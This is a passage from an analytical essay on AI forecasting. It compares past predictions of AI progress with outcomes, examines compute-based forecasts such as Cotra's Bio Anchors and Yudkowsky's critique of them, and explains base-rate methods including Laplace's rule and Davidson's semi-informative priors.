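The last row looks like by far the largest miss. The question was about problems as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, famous puzzles that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years ahead of the median forecast. Formal validation could take several years. His own forecast was little better: he had given such a solution a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He had assumed a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new.

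Todd expected faster AI progress than most of the panel, yet both of his forecasts that missed badly were too low. He explains that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he also misjudged the shape of the curve. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 percent in half a year, a forecaster who expects another two points every half-year will predict 12 percent two years later, while one who expects it to keep doubling will predict 64 percent, although scores have to level off as they approach 100 percent.

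One of Todd's examples depends on a figure that changed while he was writing. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the companies reached $100 billion by July. In September, news outlets put OpenAI alone at $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected this to $50 billion. The $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because the companies count sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays a provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales.

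Todd's conclusion still holds after the correction. He puts Anthropic at about $65 billion in September, and adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives $115 billion. Counting both companies by OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's figure too, but the total would fall to $90 billion only if cloud providers were keeping $25 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion. The July date is less certain because it depends on how these sales were counted in that month's total.

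The correction does make a different forecast less likely to be right. Todd's own median for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he already suspected was too high. To reach it in the three months after September, revenue would have had to grow by two-thirds from $135 billion, or almost double from $115 billion.

Epoch AI's verdict is mild and Todd's is harsh, mostly because they judged different forecasters. Both report that AI scored about 40 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's respondents expected human-level AI soon, and their median forecast, made about a year ahead, matched that score. The panel Todd reviewed held more ordinary views and had about seven months more information, but it predicted only 32 percent for the end of 2026, which was much too low. The reviews also cover different periods, since Epoch AI's ends in December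 2025 and several of the largest misses Todd reports came in 2026. The two verdicts agree on revenue, which both groups underestimated.

Both also come from people with a stake in the question. Epoch AI wrote its review with the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, and Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. The scores are public, though, and a sceptic who recalculated them would find that the forecasts erred in the same direction.

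### Dates from company leaders

Todd found that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a claim at the far end of that range. He said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. The first deadline passed in September 2025. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, eighteen months after the claim.

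Anthropic is only one company, and the one most likely to use Claude for everything. Amodei's forecast is easier to read as a claim about code in general, and if that is what he meant, it failed by more. However, Claude's share of Anthropic's code may have passed 90 percent some time before September 2026. Writing code is also only part of the job, since Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review what Claude writes.

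Even on the narrow reading, it is as hard to correct a longer forecast using this miss as it was using Simon's chess forecast. If a company leader says AGI is five years away, multiplying that by three gives fifteen years, while adding one year gives six.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives company leaders a worse record than Todd does. Of the five prominent forecasts it had settled by September 2026, it counted only the one about an Olympiad gold medal as a success. The four failures include Amodei's claim about code, Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five forecasts chosen for their prominence are a poor sample. The verdict on Altman is also debatable, since Anthropic's coding agent was already bringing in revenue at a rate of over $500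 million a year by September 2025.

Writers outside the companies have also set dates that were too early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, something the scenario places a year ahead takes about eighteen months, and at 75 percent about sixteen. Todd estimates 70 to 90 percent. The result depends partly on how one averages the measures, since OpenAI's 2025 revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's forecast but scores on SWE-bench Verified fell well short.

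The scenario described the single course of events its authors thought most likely, but they also thought progress would more likely than not be slower. Progress about a third slower than in the scenario is therefore compatible with their median forecasts.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, which forecasters can extrapolate without reaching a ceiling at 100 percent. Its main figure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that the horizon on its tasks, most of which involve software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

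The two sets of tasks differ, so comparing those lengths is only a rough check on the trend. An increase from 1 hour to 27 hours in twenty months is almost five doublings, or about one every four months. If a doubling time of 3.6 months lasted, the horizon would grow tenfold each year.

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, and METR measures the horizon on tasks with answers it can check, so the figure does not mean that the model can replace an employee for 27 hours. The horizon for 80 percent success is shorter, which is why the forecasts that Todd scored mention only three hours. METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but it cannot measure the pace there as precisely.

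### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecaster who gets a date wrong can still be right about how uncertain it was. The computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini tested this in late 2024 by asking his readers thirty questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked them to answer with ranges that they were 90 percent sure would contain the correct answers. One question was what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest.

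Carlini (2025) could tell that readers had misjudged their own uncertainty before any outcome was known. On the programming question, their ranges were so narrow and so scattered that no result could fall inside more than half of them. If the readers had judged their uncertainty well, about 90 percent of the ranges would have contained the result. They could have answered "between 0 and 100 percent", a range certain to contain it.

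He found the same overconfidence throughout the survey, among people who expected AGI soon and people who thought language models would never be useful. A few readers were 90 percent sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. OpenAI had reached the top of that range by October 2025.

Carlini's readers chose to take part, so they may not resemble professional forecasters. But his method can show that forecasters' ranges are too narrow, which scoring only their medians would miss. Suppose one forecaster expects a test score of 40 percent, with a range of 38 to 42, and another expects 40 with a range of 15 to 80. If the score is 60, their medians are equally wrong, but only the first forecaster was misled about what to prepare for. Someone who has learned that recent forecasts were too low should therefore widen their range as well as raise their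 median.

### What the tests leave out

A forecaster can predict every test score correctly and still be wrong about human-level AI, because people disagree about what the tests measure. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects human-level AI to take several decades. They disagree mostly about how much high scores mean, and much less about how fast scores will rise. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views of long-term risk, so it didn't show whose views to trust.

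One reason is that good tests need clear tasks. RE-Bench has seven self-contained problems with quick feedback, while a real research project can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Revenue is some evidence that AI is useful outside such tests, and it has grown faster than even enthusiasts expected. But, as most forecasters expected, AI has not yet had large effects on employment or economic output. That may be partly because working products usually take time to come into wide use and partly because there is work AI still cannot do, but the test scores don't show how much each matters.

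The tournament's superforecasters evidently thought the untested part of people's work was large. Hadshar reports that they gave a 50 percent chance that by 2060 one system would pass four tests: a two-hour conversation with suspicious judges, questions from many fields, interview-level programming problems and a difficult video game. In a survey just after the tournament, they gave only a 13 percent chance that by 2070 AI would be a cheap substitute for human labour in general, or would transform the economy as much as such a substitute. If a system passes the four tests thirty years early, their 2060 date will have been badly wrong. Their 13 percent will look much too low if a system that passes such tests can do most of what people's jobs require, but it could still be reasonable if most of the difficulty lies in work that no test covers.

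## Forecasts of AI from computing power

Some forecasters try to base their dates on something they can measure, the computing power available for AI, rather than on guesswork. They estimate how much human-level AI would need, project how fast the available amount will grow, and find the year when there will be enough. The best-known forecast of this kind, from 2020, gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2052. Measurements have since shown that one of its growth rates was far too low, and a 2025 version of the calculation gives a date around 2030.

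### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec published an early forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He started with the retina, because scientists understood its computations better than those of any other part of the brain. From it he estimated that matching the whole brain would take about ten trillion operations per second. He then extended a graph of computer speeds, projected that supercomputers would reach that level by about 2010, and forecast human-level AI for the same time. Computers were improving so quickly that a tenfold error in his estimate would have moved the date by only three or four years.

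Supercomputers had reached that speed by 2008, as Yudkowsky (2021) notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, but human-level AI did not follow. The forecast failed partly because Moravec counted only the computing power needed to run a mind. A modern neural network must first be trained, meaning it adjusts itself to an enormous number of examples, and this takes far more computation than running the finished network. Moravec could hardly have known this, because in 1988 a programmer wrote a chess program and ran it without a long training phase.

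In 1999 Moravec moved his date to about 2040, thirty years later than the date he had given eleven years earlier. His forecast had slipped by about 2.7 years for each year that passed, so basing it on computing power did not prevent the pattern in the "always twenty years away" joke.

### Cotra's six anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy released *Draft report on AI timelines*, a much more elaborate version that included training. It forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI would probably need to be about as capable as a person. The report became known as "Bio Anchors" because Cotra based her estimates of the computation required on six comparisons with biology.

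| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed for training, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain computes while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 10³³ | 30% |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| What all animals' nervous systems computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

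The first figure is the product of the brain's speed, perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the time it takes to grow up, about 10⁹ seconds, or thirty years. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at a time and 10⁵ operations per second for each animal, roughly the figure for a tiny worm. The *horizon* is how long a system must act before it finds out how well it did. It is a second for a gambler at a slot machine and may be ten years for someone who starts a company. The weights add up to 90 percent because Cotra kept the other 10 percent for the possibility that all six estimates were much too low, as Epoch AI explains.

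For comparison, training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations at the time, so 10³³ would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, more than a hundred times the world's yearly output. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

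*Effective compute* is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company uses three times as much computing power as last year, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown sixfold. Cotra's projections gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. She warned that her numbers were "very much in flux" and that she had concentrated on the structure of the calculation.

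### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky objected to the structure of the argument. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much computing power AI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph computing power, but they have no graph of knowledge and know almost nothing about how the computing requirement falls as knowledge grows, so they cannot determine the date from a study of the retina, however careful.

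Yudkowsky's best example is electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts. Computers use energy so differently from brains that the comparison is useless, and he expected them to use computation just as differently. He thought comparing AI with evolution was even worse, because researchers were bound to find something more efficient than repeating the history of animal life. An estimate based on evolution would therefore be too high.

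Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied that computing power is a better basis for forecasts than wattage because AI systems had improved steadily as they used more computing power. That pattern has continued, which makes computing power sensible to track, but it doesn't show that human-level AI will arrive when computers reach any particular multiple of the brain's computing power.

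Yudkowsky also doubted that a single rate could describe progress in algorithms. By his arithmetic, Cotra's rate implied that AI had become about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI achievement of 2021 when given fifty times the computing power. He found this absurd because the neural networks of 2006 stopped working when researchers made them more than a few layers deep.

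Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra with the report, answered with a comparison from chess. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. By that measure, the gain from software was much smaller than the gain from hardware. But he added that 1995 software could not reach the 2015 standard on any realistic amount of computing power, and by that measure software mattered far more. The measured rate of progress in algorithms therefore depends on whether the benchmark is an old achievement or a new one.

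### An upper limit or a date?

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends a more modest use of the method, which treats 2052 as a rough upper limit. He argues that if people could afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force in 2052, they would probably have human-level AI by then, whether through that route or a cheaper one. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) quotes Cotra making the same argument, though she treated her result as a central estimate because other obstacles, such as a lack of suitable training data, might cause delay.

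An upper limit is useful only if the brute-force route would work. Yudkowsky suspected that it would not, and that networks like GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level one might expect of GPT-4. AI systems have since gone far beyond GPT-4, which is evidence in Karnofsky's favour, though not an exact test of Yudkowsky's prediction, because companies also changed how they train these systems.

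In Yudkowsky's essay, written as a dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that if the calculation gives no information about when AI will arrive, he can't also know that its date is too late. Yudkowsky concedes the point and separates his two opinions. He thinks we can learn very little from the method, and he expects AI sooner for other reasons.

### Does every forecast say thirty years?

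Yudkowsky thought the calculation had little connection to the answer, and he suspected that it produced a plausible date because modellers adjust uncertain inputs, perhaps without noticing, until the date sounds reasonable. Platt's law is the half-serious rule that any AI forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the forecast is made, and Cotra's report put it 32 years away. In Yudkowsky's imagined dialogue with Open Philanthropy, when Open Philanthropy mentions its estimate of progress in algorithms, he replies that he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had produced the thirty years.

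The forecasts based on computing power do not follow the law very closely.

| Year of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast date | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Moravec | 2010 | 22 years |
| 1999 | Moravec | 2040 | 41 years |
| 2001 | Ray Kurzweil (a $1,000 computer that matches the brain) | 2023 | 22 years |
| 2020 | Cotra | 2052 | 32 years |
| 2022 | Cotra, revised personal view | 2040 | 18 years |
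| 2023 | Tom Davidson | 2043 | 20 years |
| 2025 | John Crox | 2030 | 5 years |

Only one of the seven forecasts gave a wait within five years of thirty. In AI Impacts' wider, cleaned collection, however, the median wait was thirty years, which matches Platt's law. Matthew Barnett drew the law over a chart of such predictions and thought it fitted well for a joke. Karnofsky disagreed, and expected a line fitted to the data to predict a wait of more than thirty years for a forecast made in 2020. Barnett fitted one and accepted that it did not match the law. The match improved when he removed all forecasts of dates after 2100, but he admitted this was arbitrary.

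"Thirty years" is therefore near the middle of the recorded forecasts, though any particular forecaster may say something quite different. Even if Cotra's forecast matched it exactly, that would not show that she had tuned her inputs, because an honest calculation could also give thirty years. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy replies that the same method would also have given about 2050 in earlier years. If so, it would have put AI about fifty years away in 2000, and the predicted date would not have moved since (a slip of 0). Yudkowsky suspected that nobody could have applied the method that way without hindsight.

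Karnofsky also pointed out that people who used the report reached different conclusions. His own median was forty years away, and he knew several people whose medians were fifteen years or less. This is good evidence that the report did not push everyone toward thirty years. The spread is also what one would expect from Yudkowsky's complaint about adjustable inputs, because if a calculation can support both fifteen years and forty, its result depends mostly on the user's choices.

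However, changing the inputs shifts the forecast only so far. In 2022 Scott Alexander changed five inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet at once, including the weights on the anchors and the limit on spending, and the median moved from 2052 to about 2065. Some of his changes offset each other, so a determined modeller could have moved it further.

Karnofsky was less convincing on Moravec. He argued that Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 would look impressive if AI arrived around 2060, and more so if it arrived by 2040, since most people in 1988 did not expect it at all. That standard is generous compared with Fye and colleagues' 30 percent rule, under which human-level AI would have had to arrive between about 2003 and 2017.

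### What the 2020 forecast got wrong

Davidson, who also wrote a separate forecast from base rates, published a revised model in 2023. Accounting for AI's help in developing better AI moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 Crox compared the model's assumptions with measurements by Epoch AI. Alexander used this comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) to work out why Cotra's date now looked too late.

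He found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computation, and so had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. They had not accounted for training runs getting longer, but that mattered less than their large error on algorithms. They had expected algorithmic efficiency to improve about 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimated 3-fold. Over ten years, the lower rate makes algorithms about 14 times as efficient and the higher rate about 59,000 times.

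Cotra had taken her rate mainly from a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, a 2012 network. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but nobody could yet test a transformative system. She wrote that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of the model.

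Alexander reports that later research found progress up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Matching a 2012 network was an easy task by 2019. Christiano made much the same point about chess. Cotra's caution made the error worse, but her estimate would have been too low without it, because halving every 16 months is only about a 1.7-fold improvement a year, far below 3-fold.

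In total, according to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. He also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical computing power alone, so he may have used the number twice by mistake. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5. The effect on the date is easy to calculate from Alexander's remark that the model has to cross about twelve orders of magnitude, a trillionfold increase:

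years needed = 12 ÷ log₁₀(growth per year)

| Growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold a year | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold a year | 11.7 | 2032 |

This calculation simplifies Cotra's model, which used a range of requirements instead of one and growth rates that changed over time. But it reproduces the dates surprisingly well and shows how much they depend on the growth rate. It also supports Alexander's emphasis on algorithms, because correcting only their growth rate from 1.3 to 3 shortens the 21.6 years to about 13.

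Crox made two changes to the online version of Davidson's model that together moved its forecast from 2040 to around 2030. Alexander attributes the 2030 date only to the first change, the use of Epoch AI's figures. The faster growth rates in those figures moved the date only to late 2034. Crox also judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. He used this to estimate how much more computation AI would need to do all of them, which lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², a 5,000-fold reduction. That change alone would have moved the date to 2032.

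The growth rates come from measurements, but the 2.5 percent is a judgement that Crox admitted was hard to base on data. The 2.5 percent also replaces the comparison with the brain, the part of the method that Yudkowsky had attacked. So a better figure for algorithms does not fully fix the original calculation.

### A bad input or a bad method?

Alexander allows for two verdicts on Cotra's forecast. The favourable one is that the method was sound but one input was wrong. AI did improve mainly through more computing power and better use of it, as Cotra had assumed. The strange anchors had little effect on the forecast because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, gives nearly the same result.

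Yudkowsky had expected some new approach to make such calculations obsolete, and by Alexander's account none had appeared by early 2026. The closest candidate was the practice, begun around 2024, of letting models use more computation on each answer, which Alexander considers too small a change to count. Yudkowsky also argued that AI would come sooner than Cotra thought, through either existing methods or new ones. If current forecasts are right, he was correct that it would come sooner, though existing methods contributed more than he expected.

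On an unfavourable view, a calculation is uninformative if one neglected input can move its answer by a decade. In 2022 the blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that Cotra's elaborate model really depended on one or two numbers, and mentioned only in passing that its algorithm forecast had a weak basis. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, noted that the model treated rates like that of algorithmic progress as fixed values, which made its range of dates too narrow. That may be why Cotra's report gave less than a 10 percent chance of AI by 2030.

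The uncertainty about the requirement is even larger. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors differ by seventeen orders of magnitude, a gap that would take between sixteen and seventeen years to cross at 10.7-fold growth a year and about thirty-one at 3.6-fold. Forecasters can check the growth rates each year but can't check the requirement until human-level AI exists, so the method is more useful for updating a forecast than for making the initial one.

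The measurements have refuted Cotra's growth rate, but it is too early to conclude that her forecast of 2052 was wrong. Alexander calls that date implausible and says that most current estimates lie between the late 2020s and the 2040s. But in spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still expected the chance of AGI to reach 50% in the 2050s. Alexander also remarks that the corrected date of 2030 "matches the current vibes". That match is weak evidence for the date if, as Yudkowsky suspected, modellers tend to stop adjusting when the answer sounds reasonable.

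The newest models are still sensitive to such choices. The model that Kokotajlo and Lifland released in late 2025 extrapolates the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, without relying on comparisons with the brain. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had, and they attributed more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence.

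### Dates that moved nearer

Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to 2040, a slip of −5. The slip from Davidson's 2043 to Crox's 2030 was −6.5, though Crox forecast the automation of the whole economy, a different target from Cotra's. Moravec's date had moved later, in line with the saying about AI, but these dates moved nearer by at least five years for each year that passed. Readers can also trace the reasons for the change. If Epoch AI's estimate of progress in algorithms turned out to be too high, anyone could calculate how much later the forecast date would have to be.

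Present evidence suggests that Cotra's date was too late, so a forecaster who added the usual delay would have made it less accurate. Alexander describes a related error, which he calls the "safe uncertainty fallacy": assuming that AI is far away because a model is uncertain.

The forecast dates could still move later. Crox expected that computing power could keep growing at its recent pace only until around 2030, because the next generation of data centres would then cost hundreds of billions of dollars per company. As an illustration, assume that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2030 and 2.5-fold a year after that. If human-level AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, it arrives in about 2034. If it needs a thousand times more than that, it arrives in about 2042. Without the slowdown, underestimating the requirement by the same factor would move the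 date by only three years.

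## Base rates: what decades without success say about the next twenty years

Instead of estimating how much computing power human-level AI needs, a forecaster can use a cruder measure, which is how long researchers have tried to build it without success. They have been trying for seventy years, since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. This record is fairly weak evidence against success in the next twenty years, unless the forecaster would have expected in 1956 that success would come quickly.

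### When "always twenty years away" is correct

The *hazard rate* is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If human-level AI had a constant hazard rate of 3.4 percent, the chance of twenty more years without it would be 0.966²⁰, or one half. The median wait would be twenty years, and it would still be twenty years after any number of failures. (For the twenty-sided die, the average wait is twenty rolls but the median is only fourteen.)

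Until it decays, a radioactive atom with a half-life of twenty years always has a median decay date twenty years away. If someone asks a physicist in 1986, 2006 and 2026 when a particular atom will decay, and it still hasn't decayed, the physicist's median dates will be 2006, 2026 and 2046. The median date moves back one year for every year that passes, a slip of 1, yet all three forecasts were right when the physicist made them, because an atom that has lasted forty years is no closer to decaying than a new one.

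The physicist is also well calibrated. Across many such atoms, half of those that haven't decayed at the time of a forecast will decay within the next twenty years. But the record for a single atom can look terrible. If the physicist makes a forecast every year and the atom decays after sixty years, the first forty forecasts miss and only the last twenty come true. Someone who checked just before the decay would find about forty misses and no successes. Those misses all come from one long wait, and one atom in eight lasts that long.

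If human-level AI had a 3.4 percent chance of arriving each year, seventy years without it would happen about 9 percent of the time. Physicists know an atom's half-life from measuring huge numbers of identical atoms. But there is only one history of AI research, so anyone who assumed 3.4 percent in 1956 should by now doubt that figure.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to forecast an event whose rate is unknown. His example was a person who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day and that, before any evidence, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

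For AI, let *p* be the unknown chance of success in a year. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which averages 1/(*n* + 1) over all values of *p*. The chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1) by the same reasoning. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that *m* more years will fail after *n* already have, and the remainder is the chance of success:

chance of success within *m* more years = *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

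From 1956 to 2026 there were 70 years without success, so *n* is 70. The chance of success within the next twenty years is 20/91, or about 22 percent. The chance reaches one half after 71 years, which puts the median date at 2097. After one more year without success, the median wait will be 72 years and the median date will slip by two years, to 2099.

| Year | Years of failure | Chance within 20 years | Median wait | Median date |
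|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 0 | 95% | 1 year | 1957 |
| 1976 | 20 | 49% | 21 years | 1997 |
| 1996 | 40 | 33% | 41 years | 2037 |
| 2026 | 70 | 22% | 71 years | 2097 |

The fusion forecasts that Turchi remembered, which also had a slip of 2, fit this pattern almost exactly. Someone who knows only that a technology has not arrived, and who assumes the same chance of arrival every year, should have a slip of 1 if they are certain of that chance and more than 1 if they are not. A slip below 1, like the 0.57 to 0.75 from straight lines fitted to fusion forecasts, means forecasters were relying on something else, such as progress they had seen or thought they had seen.

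### The chance in the first year

The table's first row is absurd because Laplace's rule gives researchers a 50 percent chance of building human-level AI in their first year and a 91 percent chance of building it within ten. Even in 1960, when Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work within twenty years, the rule would have given him an 80 percent chance of being right.

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson (2021) argues that this early optimism still inflates the answer after decades of failure. His report for Open Philanthropy defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines a forecaster isolated since 1956 who has learned only how much effort goes into AI research each year and that AGI does not exist yet.

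His later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, uses the Gherkin, a London tower finished in 2003, as an example of the problem. Laplace's rule would have given the tower an even chance of collapsing in its first year, although everyone knows that buildings usually last longer. The rule is more reasonable for something like Christianity, whose two thousand years of survival are the main reason to expect it to continue.

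Another flaw is that the answer depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. The chance of another quiet decade is 2/3 if a seismologist counts the past decade as one trial, but 11/21 if the seismologist counts it as ten yearly trials. In their corrected version, after *T* years without an event, the chance of another *t* years without one is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). This also gives AI a 22 percent chance of arriving within twenty years, because the unit hardly matters after seventy years without success. But they warn that their version is just as overconfident as the original when there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

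Davidson's solution is to let the forecaster choose the first-year chance. If it is 1 in *N*, the formula becomes:

chance of success within *m* more years = *m* ÷ (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Choosing 1 in 300 instead has the same effect as adding 298 imaginary years of failure to the record. Davidson looked at four reference classes to choose *N*.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-year chance |
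|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field set out to build | Eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years | At least 1 in 3,000; 1 in 300 on a cautious estimate, 1 in 50 on an optimistic one |
| Transformative technologies that researchers are trying to build now | About ten, of which he expects fewer than 0.5 to arrive in a decade | Below 1 in 100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1 in 130 |
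| Notable mathematical conjectures | The rate at which mathematicians have settled them | About 1 in 170 |

Davidson considers the first class the most relevant, but it contains only successes, so he lowered his cautious estimate. Conjectures have the best data, though they resemble AGI least, and the rate at which they are resolved may not be constant now that AI systems are settling open problems. He combined the four classes by judgement, choosing a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and a best guess of 1 in 300. He calls all four arguments fairly weak.

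In the forum discussion *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, he also accepts that knowing AGI had not arrived may have influenced his range. If so, he counted the same failure twice, first when choosing the first-year chance and again when updating it.

### How much the failures matter

The formula gives these chances of human-level AI arriving between 2026 and 2046, for three possible start dates of the effort to build it.

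| Start of the count | First-year chance 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43% | 14% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| 1956 | 22% | 11% | 5.1% | 1.8% |
| 1650 | 5.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% |

Davidson suggests a start date of 2000, because around then a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a brain's, or 1650, because philosophers were starting to describe rational thought as a system of symbols. The start date matters a great deal under Laplace's rule but very little if the first-year chance is 1 in 1,000. Davidson also argues that years before 1956 should count for less, because technology advanced more slowly then. Discounting those years would bring the bottom row closer to the middle one.

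Davidson's most useful result is that if the chance of AGI in the first year of research was 1 in 300, seventy years of failure reduce the yearly chance only to 1 in 370. Someone who had good reason in 1956 to expect AGI to take centuries should hardly be surprised that it hasn't arrived after seventy years. So someone who now gives AGI a 1 or 2 percent chance within twenty years can't justify that number mainly by pointing to the failures. They need either evidence about AI itself or a reason to have thought from the start that AGI would be extremely hard.

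The size of the reduction also depends on how sure the forecaster was of the initial rate. If that rate was 1 in 100 a year and a century of failure follows, the yearly chance falls to 1 in 200 at Davidson's preferred setting. A much more confident forecaster would reduce it only to 1 in 110, while a much less confident one would reduce it to 1 in 1,100. Someone certain of the initial rate would never reduce it, like the physicist with the atom.

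If a forecaster allows that AGI may be impossible, a lower estimate of early success can lead to a higher forecast now. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave a 20 percent chance that AGI was impossible and otherwise followed Laplace's rule. The rule gives early success a high probability, so after decades without it, they would be more than 90 percent sure by 2020 that AGI was impossible. They would give it less than a 2 percent chance by 2036. Davidson calculates that if they had started with a first-year chance of 1 in 100 instead, they would be only 29 percent sure that AGI was impossible and would give it a 6.3 percent chance by 2036.

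### Counting effort instead of years

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1960 the same weight as 2026, although far more people now work on AI, with far better computers. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI, or as a 1 percent increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far.

For research, he estimates from the number of published papers that the field has grown by about 11 percent a year, compared with 4.3 percent for American research as a whole, which he treats as normal. AI research has had about two and a half times as many trials per year as a typical field, so in the formula the past 70 years count as 175 and the next 20 as 50. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, this raises the chance of success by 2046 from 5.1 to 9.5 percent.

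Under Laplace's rule the same change makes almost no difference, and the estimate stays at 22 percent. Faster growth means more chances to succeed in the future but also more failures in the past. The estimate rises only if the growth itself speeds up.

Growth in computing power has sped up. By Davidson's figures, the largest amount used to train one system grew by almost 18 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between 1956 and 2020, or about 0.28 a year. Scott Alexander checked Cotra's forecast against measured growth of 3.6-fold a year, or about 0.56 orders of magnitude. If that rate held from 2020 to 2026, the total since 1956 is now about 21 orders of magnitude. Another twenty years at the same rate would add 11 more, and Laplace's rule would give a chance of success of 11/32, or roughly 35 percent. If growth returned to its older average after 2030, the chance would be about 24 percent.

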